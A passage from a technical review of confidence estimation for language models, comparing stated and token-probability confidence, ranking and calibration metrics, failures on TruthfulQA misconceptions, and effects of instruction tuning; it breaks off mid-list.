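The highest possible area under the curve of accuracy against coverage is .66 for an accuracy of 30% and nearly 1 for an accuracy of 90%. A large difference in this area between TriviaQA and TruthfulQA may therefore come mostly from the difficulty of the questions. Two methods on the same benchmark can also differ in accuracy, and so in this area, if they choose different answers, as they did in these experiments.

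Some papers plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and call the area AUARC. This reverses the horizontal axis but leaves the area the same if both plots treat ties the same way. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that many implementations join the points with straight lines and, by convention, set accuracy to 1 when the model rejects every answer. A coarse score produces few points, so those lines can span much of the plot.

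The ten-answer example shows how misleading straight lines between thresholds are. Its thresholds let the model answer four questions with an accuracy of .75, eight with .625, or all ten with .60. The alternative is a step curve, which raises accuracy only when the model reaches the next threshold.

| Confidence given to the ten answers | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | .748 | .670 |
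| .60 for every answer | .800 | .600 |

If straight lines connect the points, a constant score beats the reported one even though it cannot distinguish between answers. Its line runs from the overall accuracy of .60 up to 1, and no threshold can produce the accuracies in between.

In Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B, agreement among four samples had the highest of five average areas (.808) when the points on the curve were joined by straight lines, and the lowest (.683) when they were joined by steps. Token confidence had an area of .723 either way because it has almost no ties. Kim and Kang's rule, which orders tied answers at random and takes the average, also avoids the artificial gain. In the ten-answer example, it gives .685 for the reported scores and .600 for the constant score.

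## Comparing stated and token confidence on the same answers

Even when a researcher compares stated and token confidence on the same answers and grades, the choice of scoring context can reverse the result. Token confidence is the probability of an answer given the text before it, called the scoring context, which the researcher has to choose. Stated confidence doesn't require this choice because it is a number the model has already written.

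Kim and Kang tested how much the scoring context matters, using five open models and four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Each combination of a model and a question set is one setting, for a total of 20.

### One answer in two contexts

The prompt asks the model for a short guess and the probability that the guess is correct. Suppose the model is asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and it replies "Arthritis" with a probability of .9. The researcher grades the answer as wrong and keeps the answer, grade and stated probability fixed. To calculate token confidence, the researcher then gives the model a context followed by the saved answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token in that answer.

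| Scoring context | Text before "Arthritis" |
|---|---|
| Bare question | The question about knuckles and nothing else |
| Confidence prompt | The request for a short guess and a probability, the same question, and the marker "Guess:" |

The score is the length-averaged token probability, and only the text before the answer differs between the two contexts.

Averaged over the 20 settings, token confidence had an AUROC of .568 when measured after the bare question and .757 when measured after the confidence prompt that produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of .702 in both comparisons because the stated numbers and the grades were the same. Stated confidence therefore appears to rank answers better than token confidence if a researcher uses the bare question, but worse if they use the confidence prompt.

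Mean token confidence rose from .149 to .732 when the prompt asked for a short guess instead of giving only the question, probably because a chat model usually answers a bare question with a full sentence. "Arthritis" is then an improbable first word, even if the full sentence would name arthritis, but it is a natural reply to a request for a short guess. AUROC also changed because the bare question lowered some scores by a larger proportion than others. An equal proportional reduction would have left AUROC the same. Token confidence after a bare question therefore partly measures how unusual the answer's wording is.

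The better score also changed within individual settings, in 8 of the 20 by ECE and in 8 by AUROC. These counts include only changes that the confidence intervals support. In an earlier version of the experiment, with three models and 12 settings, the better score changed in 9 settings going by the AUROC values alone, but the intervals supported only 4 of those changes.

### The instruction matters more than the starting position

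The two contexts differ in what the model is asked for and in where its answer begins. The reply to the bare question starts with the answer, while in the reply to the confidence prompt the answer follows "Guess:". In the three-model version, Kim and Kang added a third context, in which the reply to the bare question begins with "Answer:".

| Score | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .426 | .698 | .448 |
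| Token confidence, bare question | .283 | .604 | .476 |
| Token confidence, bare question and "Answer:" | .257 | .612 | .466 |
| Token confidence, confidence prompt | .358 | .762 | .392 |

Adding "Answer:" raised AUROC by only .008, while the full confidence prompt raised it by another .150. That second step changes both the instruction and the marker, so the table alone can't separate their effects. Kim and Kang changed parts of the prompt one at a time and found that the instruction matters more than where the answer starts.

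Token confidence still has to be measured from a position where the model is likely to start an answer. In an early analysis, Kim and Kang placed the answer directly after the confidence prompt and left out the "Guess:" marker. Mean token confidence was .081, compared with .783 with the marker. They discarded the lower figure because it measured how unlikely the model was to skip the marker.

The table also shows ECE getting worse as AUROC improves. Token confidence is mostly too low after the bare question and often too high after the confidence prompt. Which error is larger depends on how many answers are right. The section's main result therefore doesn't mean that one context gives better confidence scores in every respect.

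Token confidence measured after the bare question isn't unfairly low just because the answers came from the confidence prompt. Kim and Kang checked this by generating a second set of short answers with a prompt that didn't mention probability. After the bare question, the two sets had almost the same mean token confidence, with a difference of .002. After the confidence prompt, the mean was .216 higher for the answers that prompt had produced than for the other set.

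When Kim and Kang scored the second set of answers in the prompt that had produced them, token confidence had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in 11 of 12 settings. The comparison therefore favored token confidence with either prompt when they read token probabilities in the prompt that generated the answer.

Multiple-choice results are further evidence that wording causes the effect. Kim and Kang showed the three models the four options for SciQ and MMLU questions and asked for a letter, which leaves almost no choice of wording. Token confidence had a higher average AUROC than stated confidence in both contexts, by .206 after "Answer:" and .163 in the confidence prompt. Switching between the contexts did not change which type of confidence had the better AUROC in any of the six settings, but it changed which had the better ECE in two.

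### Larger models and base models

The reversal also occurred in larger models, though Kim and Kang tested only the Qwen2.5 family. For the 72-billion-parameter model, stated confidence was better on both measures after the bare question, with an average ECE .101 lower and an AUROC .209 higher. After the confidence prompt, token confidence was better on both, by .039 and .079. The ranking also reversed on both measures for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Three sizes of one model family aren't enough to show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

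Base models are harder to test because many of their replies lack a usable confidence number. Of the base models in the three-model version, only Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the format and answered a useful share of questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC .187 higher than token confidence in the bare context, but .006 lower in the confidence prompt. Instruction tuning is therefore not necessary for the effect. The base version of Mistral-7B was right on at most 4.5% of the questions in any set, so its results are weak evidence either way.

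### The TruthfulQA settings

On TruthfulQA, token confidence looks either far better calibrated than stated confidence or about the same, depending on the choice of context. The next table gives the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence minus those of token confidence in the three-model version. A positive difference favors token confidence for ECE and stated confidence for AUROC.

| Model | ECE, bare question | ECE, confidence prompt | AUROC, bare question | AUROC, confidence prompt |
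|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +.172 | +.028 | +.161 | +.033 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +.483 | +.013 | +.006 | −.053 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +.343 | +.024 | +.078 | −.114 |

The large ECE differences in the bare context probably come from low accuracy rather than from good confidence scores. If a model gets few questions right and its token confidence is low on everything, its average confidence will be close to its accuracy. The same low scores are poorly calibrated on easier questions. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama-3-8B's token confidence in the bare context was .279 higher than that of its stated confidence.

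Stated and token confidence can have similar ECEs in the confidence prompt and still both be badly calibrated, as Mistral's are. Its stated confidence must have an ECE of at least .483, since token confidence can't have an ECE below zero. Its token confidence in the confidence prompt is only .013 better, so that score's ECE is at least .470.

Which score has the higher AUROC changes with the context for Mistral and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama-3. Mistral's change means little, because its difference in the bare context is only .006. Llama-3 is an exception to the general pattern because its stated confidence still ranks answers slightly better than its token confidence in the confidence prompt. On the short answers from the second prompt, its stated confidence also ranked better in the context that had produced them, by .044. The overall result for token confidence therefore can't replace a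 test of the particular model.

### Confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence also has a context, because the prompt contains the answer that the number refers to. Kim and Kang tested how this answer affects the number by writing it after "Guess:" themselves, so that the model generated only the probability. They used the reference answer, a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and an answer of the wrong type, such as a date when the question asks for a person.

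Across the five models, right answers received a stated confidence only .056 higher than plausible wrong ones. In the three-model version, average confidence was .850 for reference answers, .783 for plausible wrong answers and .240 for answers of the wrong type. The models' confidence was a good signal of whether an answer fit the question, but a much weaker signal of whether a fitting answer was true.

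In the three-model version, which paired right and wrong answers to the same question, the right answer received higher confidence in 29.3% of pairs, lower confidence in 23.9%, and equal confidence in 46.8%. Counting ties as half, the right answer received the higher confidence 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The AUROC of .698 for stated confidence in the main experiment is much higher, but it compares answers to different questions, so it can also reflect which questions are easy. The two figures also aren't directly comparable because one covers answers the models chose and the other covers answers Kim and Kang supplied.

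Some "wrong" answers could have been rewordings of the correct answer, so Kim and Kang reviewed the closest matches by hand and removed 38 of 7,229 cases. They also ran a stricter check on 223 wrong answers that the question sets list as false, 77 of them from TruthfulQA. The reference answers received .051 more confidence on average than the false answers, but in 64.6% of the pairs the reference answer received no more confidence than the false one.

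Rewording a correct answer can change stated confidence as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong answer, or more. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer and marks one as the main form. In the three-model version, replacing the first accepted form with the main one raised stated confidence by .072 on average, and by .096 where the two strings differed. The average difference between right and plausible wrong answers in that version was .031.

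### Why earlier papers disagreed

Earlier papers reached different conclusions about which score is better partly because they compared different things. Tian and colleagues concluded in 2023 that stated confidence was usually better calibrated. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, for example, stated confidence with a single guess had an ECE of .350, compared with .445 for sampling agreement. They used sampling agreement because many providers did not return token probabilities, so the result does not directly show how stated confidence compares with token confidence.

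A year later, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked four models questions from Natural Questions, a dataset based on Google searches, and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. They measured token probabilities under the same prompt, a choice that Kim and Kang's results suggest would favor token confidence. They counted how often each kind of confidence matched the answer's grade, treating "certain" as a prediction that the answer was right.

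Token confidence had a further advantage in this comparison. Ni and colleagues used 20% of the questions to find the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but made no such adjustment to the models' stated confidence. For Llama 2 7B, token confidence matched the grade on 72.5% of answers and stated confidence on 45.1%. But the model answered 29.6% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched 70.4%. Most of the difference could come from a threshold suited to the model's low accuracy. The case for token confidence is stronger for the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT at the time, where it matched 67.4%, compared with 57.7% for calling every answer uncertain and 52.5% for stated confidence.

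More recent results also vary with the task. *I-CALM* (2026) found the two scores similarly calibrated when GPT-4o mini answered factual questions from PopQA under prompts that included the option to abstain. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found token confidence better for detecting unsafe content and hallucinations when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless cases. Under that limit, stated confidence caught an average of 15.5% of the real cases with reasoning and 10% without. The token scores in that study came from class labels, so differences in wording could not lower them as they can in free answers.

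Kim and Kang examined which prompts twelve earlier comparisons had used to obtain token probabilities. Some used a prompt that only asked for the answer, and others used one that also asked for confidence. Several did not describe the context fully enough for another researcher to reproduce it without guessing. One author did the rating, and a second pass changed five of the judgments in an early version, so the exact counts are less reliable than the finding that practice varies. Differences in context may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has rerun the earlier experiments with the same context.

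### How far the results apply

The main experiment used short English answers from open models and graded them by matching text. This kind of grading works poorly on TruthfulQA, for reasons given in the section on graders. Using the same grades for stated and token confidence makes the comparison consistent, but wrong grades can still favor one of them.

The effect remained under exact match, a stricter rule than containment. In the three-model version, the better score changed in 7 of 12 settings by AUROC, down from 9, and in 2 by ECE, down from 4. This is little help for TruthfulQA, because the exact-match accuracies reported for the five models correspond to only about 19 to 39 right answers out of 817, too few for a precise AUROC. Repeating the TruthfulQA settings with a judge model and a sample of human grades would be more informative.

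Long answers could behave differently. Many of their tokens are predictable in any context, which may reduce the prompt's effect on the average, but they can also contain several claims, so it is less clear what the confidence refers to. The experiment also leaves out closed models, because it requires token probabilities for an answer that the researcher supplies. There is strong evidence that context can reverse the comparison for small open models, but it does not establish how often this happens with current commercial ones.

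### Intervals for a difference between two scores

A paired bootstrap resamples the questions, keeping each question's grade and both confidence scores together. On each of 1,000 resamples, the researcher calculates the difference between the two scores' AUROCs and the difference between their ECEs, then finds the range of the middle 95% of differences for each metric. If a range excludes zero, the data support a difference between the two scores on that metric.

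How much the pairing narrows the interval depends on how closely the two AUROCs, $A$ and $B$, vary together:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

If each AUROC has a standard error of .02 and the correlation between them is .7, the 95% margin for their difference is ±.03. Treating the two as independent would widen the margin to ±.055, and a real difference of .04 would look like chance.

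The same method can test whether the context matters. On every resample, the researcher calculates the difference in score between stated and token confidence in each context, then subtracts one difference from the other. If the interval for the result excludes zero, the context changed the comparison. To show that the context changed which kind of confidence scored better, the interval for the difference must lie entirely above zero in one context and entirely below it in the other.

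These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. In the three-model version, stated confidence had an AUROC .094 higher than token confidence in the bare context, with an interval from .081 to .108. But in an average setting, the AUROC difference varied over a range of .219 when Kim and Kang changed the context and the string whose probability they measured. A narrow interval can therefore make the result look more certain than it is if the context is arbitrary.

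### A procedure for a fair comparison

In an earlier analysis, Kim and Kang found that measuring the probability of the reference answer, rather than the model's own, reversed the ECE comparison in 9 of 12 settings. But the two sides of that analysis also used different generated answers with different grades. When both sides used the same generated answer and grade, the comparison reversed in 2 settings.

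A fair comparison can follow these steps:

1. Generate one answer to each question with the prompt that the product will use, and save its exact text.
2. Grade each answer once, without looking at either confidence score, and use that grade for both.
3. Collect stated confidence in the way the product will, either in the same reply or in a second turn.
4. Calculate token confidence for the saved answer in the prompt that produced it, including any marker before the answer. Check that the probabilities match those from when the model wrote it, since a mismatch may mean that the answer is in the wrong position.
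5. Compare the scores only on questions where both are available, and report how many questions this excludes.
6. Report both ECE and AUROC, along with the number of errors and the share of tied pairs. Add AURC if the product will abstain when confidence is low.
7. Calculate paired bootstrap intervals for the differences.

Step 4 should use the product's real prompt, even if another prompt gives a higher AUROC, because thresholds and corrections fitted in one context may not work in another. If the product checks answers from elsewhere, such as a user or a second model, the test should use those answers. Token confidence has an advantage in the confidence prompt partly because it is scoring answers that the same prompt produced.

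Kim and Kang also recommend a checklist for reporting such comparisons. The table adds how often each choice changed which score was better in the three-model version, based only on the measured values.

| Item to report | What to specify | Changes by ECE | Changes by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Whether the model wrote it, and whether confidence came with it or afterwards | Not counted | Not counted |
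| Scored answer | The exact string whose probability the researcher measured | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Token calculation | An average over the whole answer or the first token only | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Scoring context | All the text before the answer, including markers | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Evaluation | The measures of calibration, ranking and abstention, and how ECE was estimated | 0 of 12 | Not applicable |

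The last row covers replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimates in the bare context. The way token confidence is calculated has little effect on ECE, but it changes which score has the better AUROC in a third of the settings.

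## Why confidence scores work worse on common misconceptions

Even the better of two confidence scores may be poor on TruthfulQA, because token confidence, sampling agreement and P(True) all depend on what the same model learned from text. If people often write a false answer, the model may assign its tokens high probabilities, repeat it in every sample and give "True" a high probability when asked to check it. All three scores are then high for a wrong answer.

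Suppose instead that a model has seen only a few mentions of a minor treaty, and has learned that its date falls in the nineteenth century but not the exact year. The model then spreads its probability over many years. The next table uses invented values to compare this case with the question about cracking your knuckles.

| | Knuckles | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | "Arthritis", .90 | "1871", .20 |
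| Other answers | "Nothing in particular", .10 | 16 other years, .05 each |
| Chance that two samples match | .82 | .08 |
| P(True) for the most likely answer | .85 | .40 |

The scores are all low for the treaty question, so a reader knows to look up the date, but they are all high for the knuckle question, even though the answer is false. A model's probabilities reflect how often people write an answer, whereas calibration depends on how often the answer is true. The two usually agree on trivia, because most people who write about a treaty give the right year. They differ on TruthfulQA because Lin and colleagues looked for questions with popular wrong answers.

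### Errors that a model repeats

The most direct evidence that several scores fail together comes from ordinary trivia and science questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, then sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer. They tested how well several scores separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table shows each score's AUROC for both comparisons, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

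| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | .754 | .563 |
| P(True) | .788 | .664 |
| Semantic entropy | .882 | .463 |
| Activation probe | .909 | .807 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors is low almost by definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples don't vary. At best, these errors tie with correct answers that are also unanimous, which gives an AUROC of .5. P(True) was not used to select the errors, so its fall from .788 to .664 is better evidence of a shared failure. It still did better than chance, so the failures overlap only partly.

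Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on SciQ, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Popular misconceptions may not cause most of these self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. A popular misconception should produce the same error in both models, although the overlap could also be low because the larger model is more accurate.

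Newer models also repeat errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* took each model's answers to 99 TriviaQA questions and compared each answer with three more samples. All three samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement between the answer and the samples had AUROCs of .765 and .790, compared with .956 and .937 for stated confidence. Both models made few errors, and three samples are a weak test of repetition, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time will repeat it in all three samples only about a third of the time.

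Reasoning before the answer seems to make errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and sampled eight answers to each problem from five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. With reasoning, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was higher in all ten comparisons, by a median of .133. The increase was almost as large, .124, on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from .369 to .136 with reasoning, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by checking whether the samples disagreed.

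### GPT-4 on trivia and on misconceptions

In 2023, Tian and colleagues ran the first broad test of confidence scores on TruthfulQA. The models are long out of date, but the results show how large the difference between question sets can be. The table gives their figures for GPT-4. AUC is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. It depends on accuracy, so it is comparable only within a question set.

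| Score | TriviaQA ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | .078 | .445 | .950 | .462 |
| Stated number, one guess | .024 | .350 | .937 | .622 |
| Stated number, four guesses | .041 | .198 | .959 | .619 |
| Phrase, survey values | .051 | .241 | .931 | .651 |
| Phrase, fitted values | .056 | .082 | .927 | .632 |

Every score had a higher ECE on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Tian and colleagues did not report P(True) for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 its ECE was also higher on TruthfulQA (.470) than on TriviaQA (.164).

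Of the two rows for phrases, one uses survey values, which reflect how people interpret each phrase, and the other uses fitted values, which reflect how often GPT-4 was right when it used that phrase. On TruthfulQA, switching to fitted values cut ECE from .241 to .082, but AUC fell from .651 to .632. Fitting corrected for GPT-4's overconfidence but did not improve the ranking of its answers, so misconceptions were no easier to identify. On TriviaQA, the survey values were already accurate, and fitting did not improve them.

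Rescaling helped sampling agreement much less. Tian and colleagues raised each answer's share of the samples to a fitted power and made the shares add up to 1 again. The Brier score for agreement on TruthfulQA was still .362 afterward, worse than the .25 from reporting .5 for every answer. This is probably because when all ten samples contain the same wrong answer, that answer's share is 1, and raising 1 to any power leaves it unchanged.

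GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the trivia and science questions, but its accuracy fell further than its confidence.

### Two question sets of similar difficulty

A model that is overconfident everywhere will have a higher ECE on any set of harder questions, so Tian and colleagues' comparison can't show that misconceptions are a special problem. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* offers a better comparison because three of the five open models it tested had fairly similar accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. Qwen-7B, for example, was right on 60% of the ARC questions and 53% of the TruthfulQA questions.

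Each model chose the option with the highest length-averaged token probability and then gave P(True) for it. The table shows AUROCs under the default wording of the P(True) prompt.

| Model | ARC, averaged tokens | ARC, P(True) | ARC, summed tokens | TruthfulQA, averaged tokens | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, summed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | .555 | .886 | .753 | .593 | .667 | .742 |
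| Qwen-1.5B | .557 | .765 | .693 | .611 | .548 | .634 |
| Phi-2 | .547 | .759 | .693 | .590 | .608 | .659 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .511 | .463 | .533 | .614 | .494 | .578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | .484 | .525 | .537 | .562 | .363 | .503 |

For Qwen-7B, checking the answer raised AUROC from .555 to .886 on ARC, but only from .593 to .667 on TruthfulQA (a gain of .074, 95% interval .020 to .129). Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B each gained about .21 on ARC and little or nothing on TruthfulQA. A difference in difficulty can't explain much of this contrast, because these models' accuracy differed by only 5 to 7 percentage points between the two sets.

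On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B fell from .614 with averaged tokens to .494 with P(True). This is weaker evidence about misconceptions because P(True) also did worse on ARC, where the model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly, close to guessing. It is a reasoning model, and the test required a one-word verdict without reasoning. TinyLlama was also near chance on ARC, so the evidence for a contrast between TruthfulQA and ARC comes from three small models.

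### Why summed token probability often did as well

Summed token probability needs no second prompt, and it beat P(True) on TruthfulQA for all five models, partly because averaging dilutes the effect of the word that matters. Suppose two options have ten tokens each and differ in one word, and the model assigns the first option's word ten times the probability of the second's. Summing the log-probabilities gives the first option 10/11 of the total, or .91, while averaging them gives it .56. With three tokens per option, averaging would give it .68. The averaged score therefore changes with the length of the options even when the relative probability of the two words doesn't. Summing avoids this dilution, though it penalizes longer options.

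The averaged score may also explain why P(True) did so well on ARC. P(True) separated most of Qwen-7B's right answers from its wrong ones, so the model probably had information that many of the chosen options were wrong. In those cases the error came from how the researcher picked the option, and P(True) could catch it. P(True) helps less with a misconception that the model would also choose if asked directly.

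The difference matters for a system that abstains. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen-7B could answer 35% of the TruthfulQA questions using summed tokens, but less than 1% using P(True). On ARC, it could answer 68% and 67%, respectively. P(True) checked answers picked by the averaged score rather than by summed tokens, so some of the advantage of summed tokens may come from better answers.

### Anchoring a score to the truth

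All these scores measure something about the model that often, but not always, goes with being right. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* proves a limit on how well such a score can rank answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, and let $I(C,S)$ be the mutual information between correctness $C$ and the score $S$, which is how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Then

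$$\left|\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(C,S)}{2p(1-p)}}.$$

If half the answers are right and the score carries .005 units of information out of a possible .69, AUROC must lie between .40 and .60. The paper also constructs a case in which token entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, carries almost no information. In that case, a true answer and a false one differ in one decisive word, and the rest of each is routine text that is equally predictable to the model. A misconception and its correction can differ in this way.

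The proposed remedy, truth anchoring, trains a small neural network on graded answers to convert a raw score into a probability of being correct. This greatly improves calibration but often barely changes how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, it cut the ECE of whole-answer token probability from .637 to .055, while AUROC went from .738 to .736. AUROC can rise sharply when the raw score tends to be higher for wrong answers. On PopQA, the AUROC of one score computed from Gemma 2 9B's activations rose from .175 to .822, but reversing the score would have given .825.

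The paper did not test truth anchoring on TruthfulQA, where the choice of graded answers used to fit the conversion would be critical. Suppose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time on trivia and 50% of the time on misconceptions. A conversion fitted on trivia gives every unanimous answer .95, which is far too high for misconceptions. A conversion fitted on misconceptions gives every unanimous answer .50, which is calibrated for those questions but doesn't distinguish true answers from myths.

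A model's activations may contain information for separating true answers from common misconceptions that its confidence score lacks. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters to tell TruthfulQA's true reference answers from its false ones. The probes reached AUROCs of .80 to .97, far above those of P(True) and semantic entropy, but only matched these two scores on standard question sets. This pattern is consistent with misconceptions distorting a model's outputs more than its internal representations.

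However, the probes classified supplied answers, not the models' own. Cho and colleagues checked for effects of length and other surface features, but probes trained on one question set had AUROCs of only .39 to .66 on others. Wording peculiar to TruthfulQA could therefore still explain some of the probes' success.

### Other explanations

Wrong or outdated reference answers could add perhaps .05 to ECE, but the ECE of GPT-4's stated confidence is .33 higher on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. Writing style is a more serious concern when a model scores answers supplied to it. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of .311 for a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another, because it scored plainly worded misconceptions above hedged truths. A similar bias could lower P(True) on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It is less likely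 to explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 wrote its own short answers.

Grading mistakes may account for some of the extra ECE on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers, although they had switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 often disagreed with a human there. Such mistakes could explain all of the extra ECE only if GPT-3.5 had rejected correct answers to about a third of the questions. P(True) still helped less on TruthfulQA than on ARC in the multiple-choice results, which didn't need a model to grade them.

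The models in the self-verification study had at most 8 billion parameters, but GPT-4 was far larger and also did badly. Stronger models still make mistakes about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions that each depended on two facts, and checked separately whether the model knew them. When it knew both, it was wrong 19% of the time at a low reasoning setting and 2.6% at a high one. More reasoning prevents most of these errors, but confidence scores may not identify the rest. *HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain of 9% to 43% of the wrong answers they gave despite having the relevant knowledge.

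TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its answers in training. A model that had memorized the right answers would be both confident and correct, which would hide how much worse confidence scores work on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared 200 generated answers with the reference answers and found no exact matches and 13 partial ones, but the models they tested are small and fairly old.

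P(True) can fail even when no misconception is involved. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), it had AUROCs of only .51 to .61 on questions about tables. For a Gemini model, its AUROC was .507, compared with .812 for stated confidence. A model may also assign higher confidence to an answer because the answer appears to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user seemed to have written them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's. Presenting TruthfulQA's misconceptions both ways would show how much of a high P(True) comes from the claim rather than its apparent author.

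At least one kind of score does better on TruthfulQA than on trivia. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) tested a measure of uncertainty based partly on how much an answer's probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. Its average AUROC on TruthfulQA was .63, which is modest but was the best of the methods they compared. On TriviaQA it was close to chance. They suggest that the measure works best when plausible answers conflict.

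Shared misconceptions are the most plausible explanation for why several scores fail together on TruthfulQA, but the evidence is indirect. The studies of repeated errors used other questions, and the studies of TruthfulQA did not check whether the same wrong answers scored high on token confidence, agreement and P(True). A researcher could test this by computing all three scores for every wrong answer, then comparing answers that match a listed misconception with those that don't.

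### Results from newer models

No published study appears to report calibration on TruthfulQA for the current frontier models. The newest models with results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.2's results on free-form answers are hard to interpret. Abbasli and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence as a phrase and found an ECE of .156 and an AUROC of .672. When they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, ECE barely changed (.149), but AUROC dropped to .290.

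The answers were graded by word overlap, and few confident answers can have counted as wrong. The Brier score without step-by-step reasoning was .063. A wrong answer with a confidence of .70 or more has a squared error of at least .49, so at most 13% of the answers can have been both wrong and that confident. With so few of these errors, a change in how some of them ranked by confidence could account for much of the drop in AUROC.

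The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 would alone add .175 to ECE if they had their own bin. The preview version of the same model had a total ECE of .086 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses different questions. This fits the older pattern, though the prompts and question formats also differed.

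At least one later model is also overconfident on other kinds of questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 123 answers to which GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. It is unknown whether this gap would be wider on misconceptions.

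## What instruction tuning does to confidence

GPT-4 and the newer models in the previous section had all been instruction-tuned, so their overconfidence may come partly from tuning as well as from misconceptions in their training text. Researchers test this by comparing a tuned model with its base model. Token confidence is usually less well calibrated after tuning, while the calibration of stated confidence improves in some experiments and gets worse in others.

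Instruction tuning often has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes replies that the reward model scores highly more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of choices without a separate reward model.

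### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an early study, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed the options, and the probability of each option's letter served as the confidence score. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. Popular misconceptions therefore don't always make token probabilities poorly calibrated, at least when the correct answer is among the options.

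Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF versions of their models looked very badly calibrated, but that rescaling the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three question sets. For example, if a tuned model gives four options probabilities of .95, .03, .01 and .01, a temperature of 2.5 changes them to .64, .16, .10 and .10. Rescaling keeps the options in the same order, so it works if tuning has mostly exaggerated the model's existing preferences. The researchers called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature could not fix.

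A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same effect in a commercial model. Before post-training, GPT-4's option probabilities closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU. Afterward, they were much further off. The comparison used unscaled probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a higher temperature would have fixed them. In tests by Tian and colleagues, rescaling did not fix the confidence estimates based on agreement among GPT-4's sampled answers.

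Post-training also made GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA, where the base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions. If the gain is real, the same training improved the model's answers and made its probabilities less reliable.

### Separating the training from the chat format

A tuned model normally receives a question in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, while a base model receives plain text. Comparing the two therefore changes both the training and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense separated these effects in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by testing three conditions:

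1. the base model with a plain-text question;
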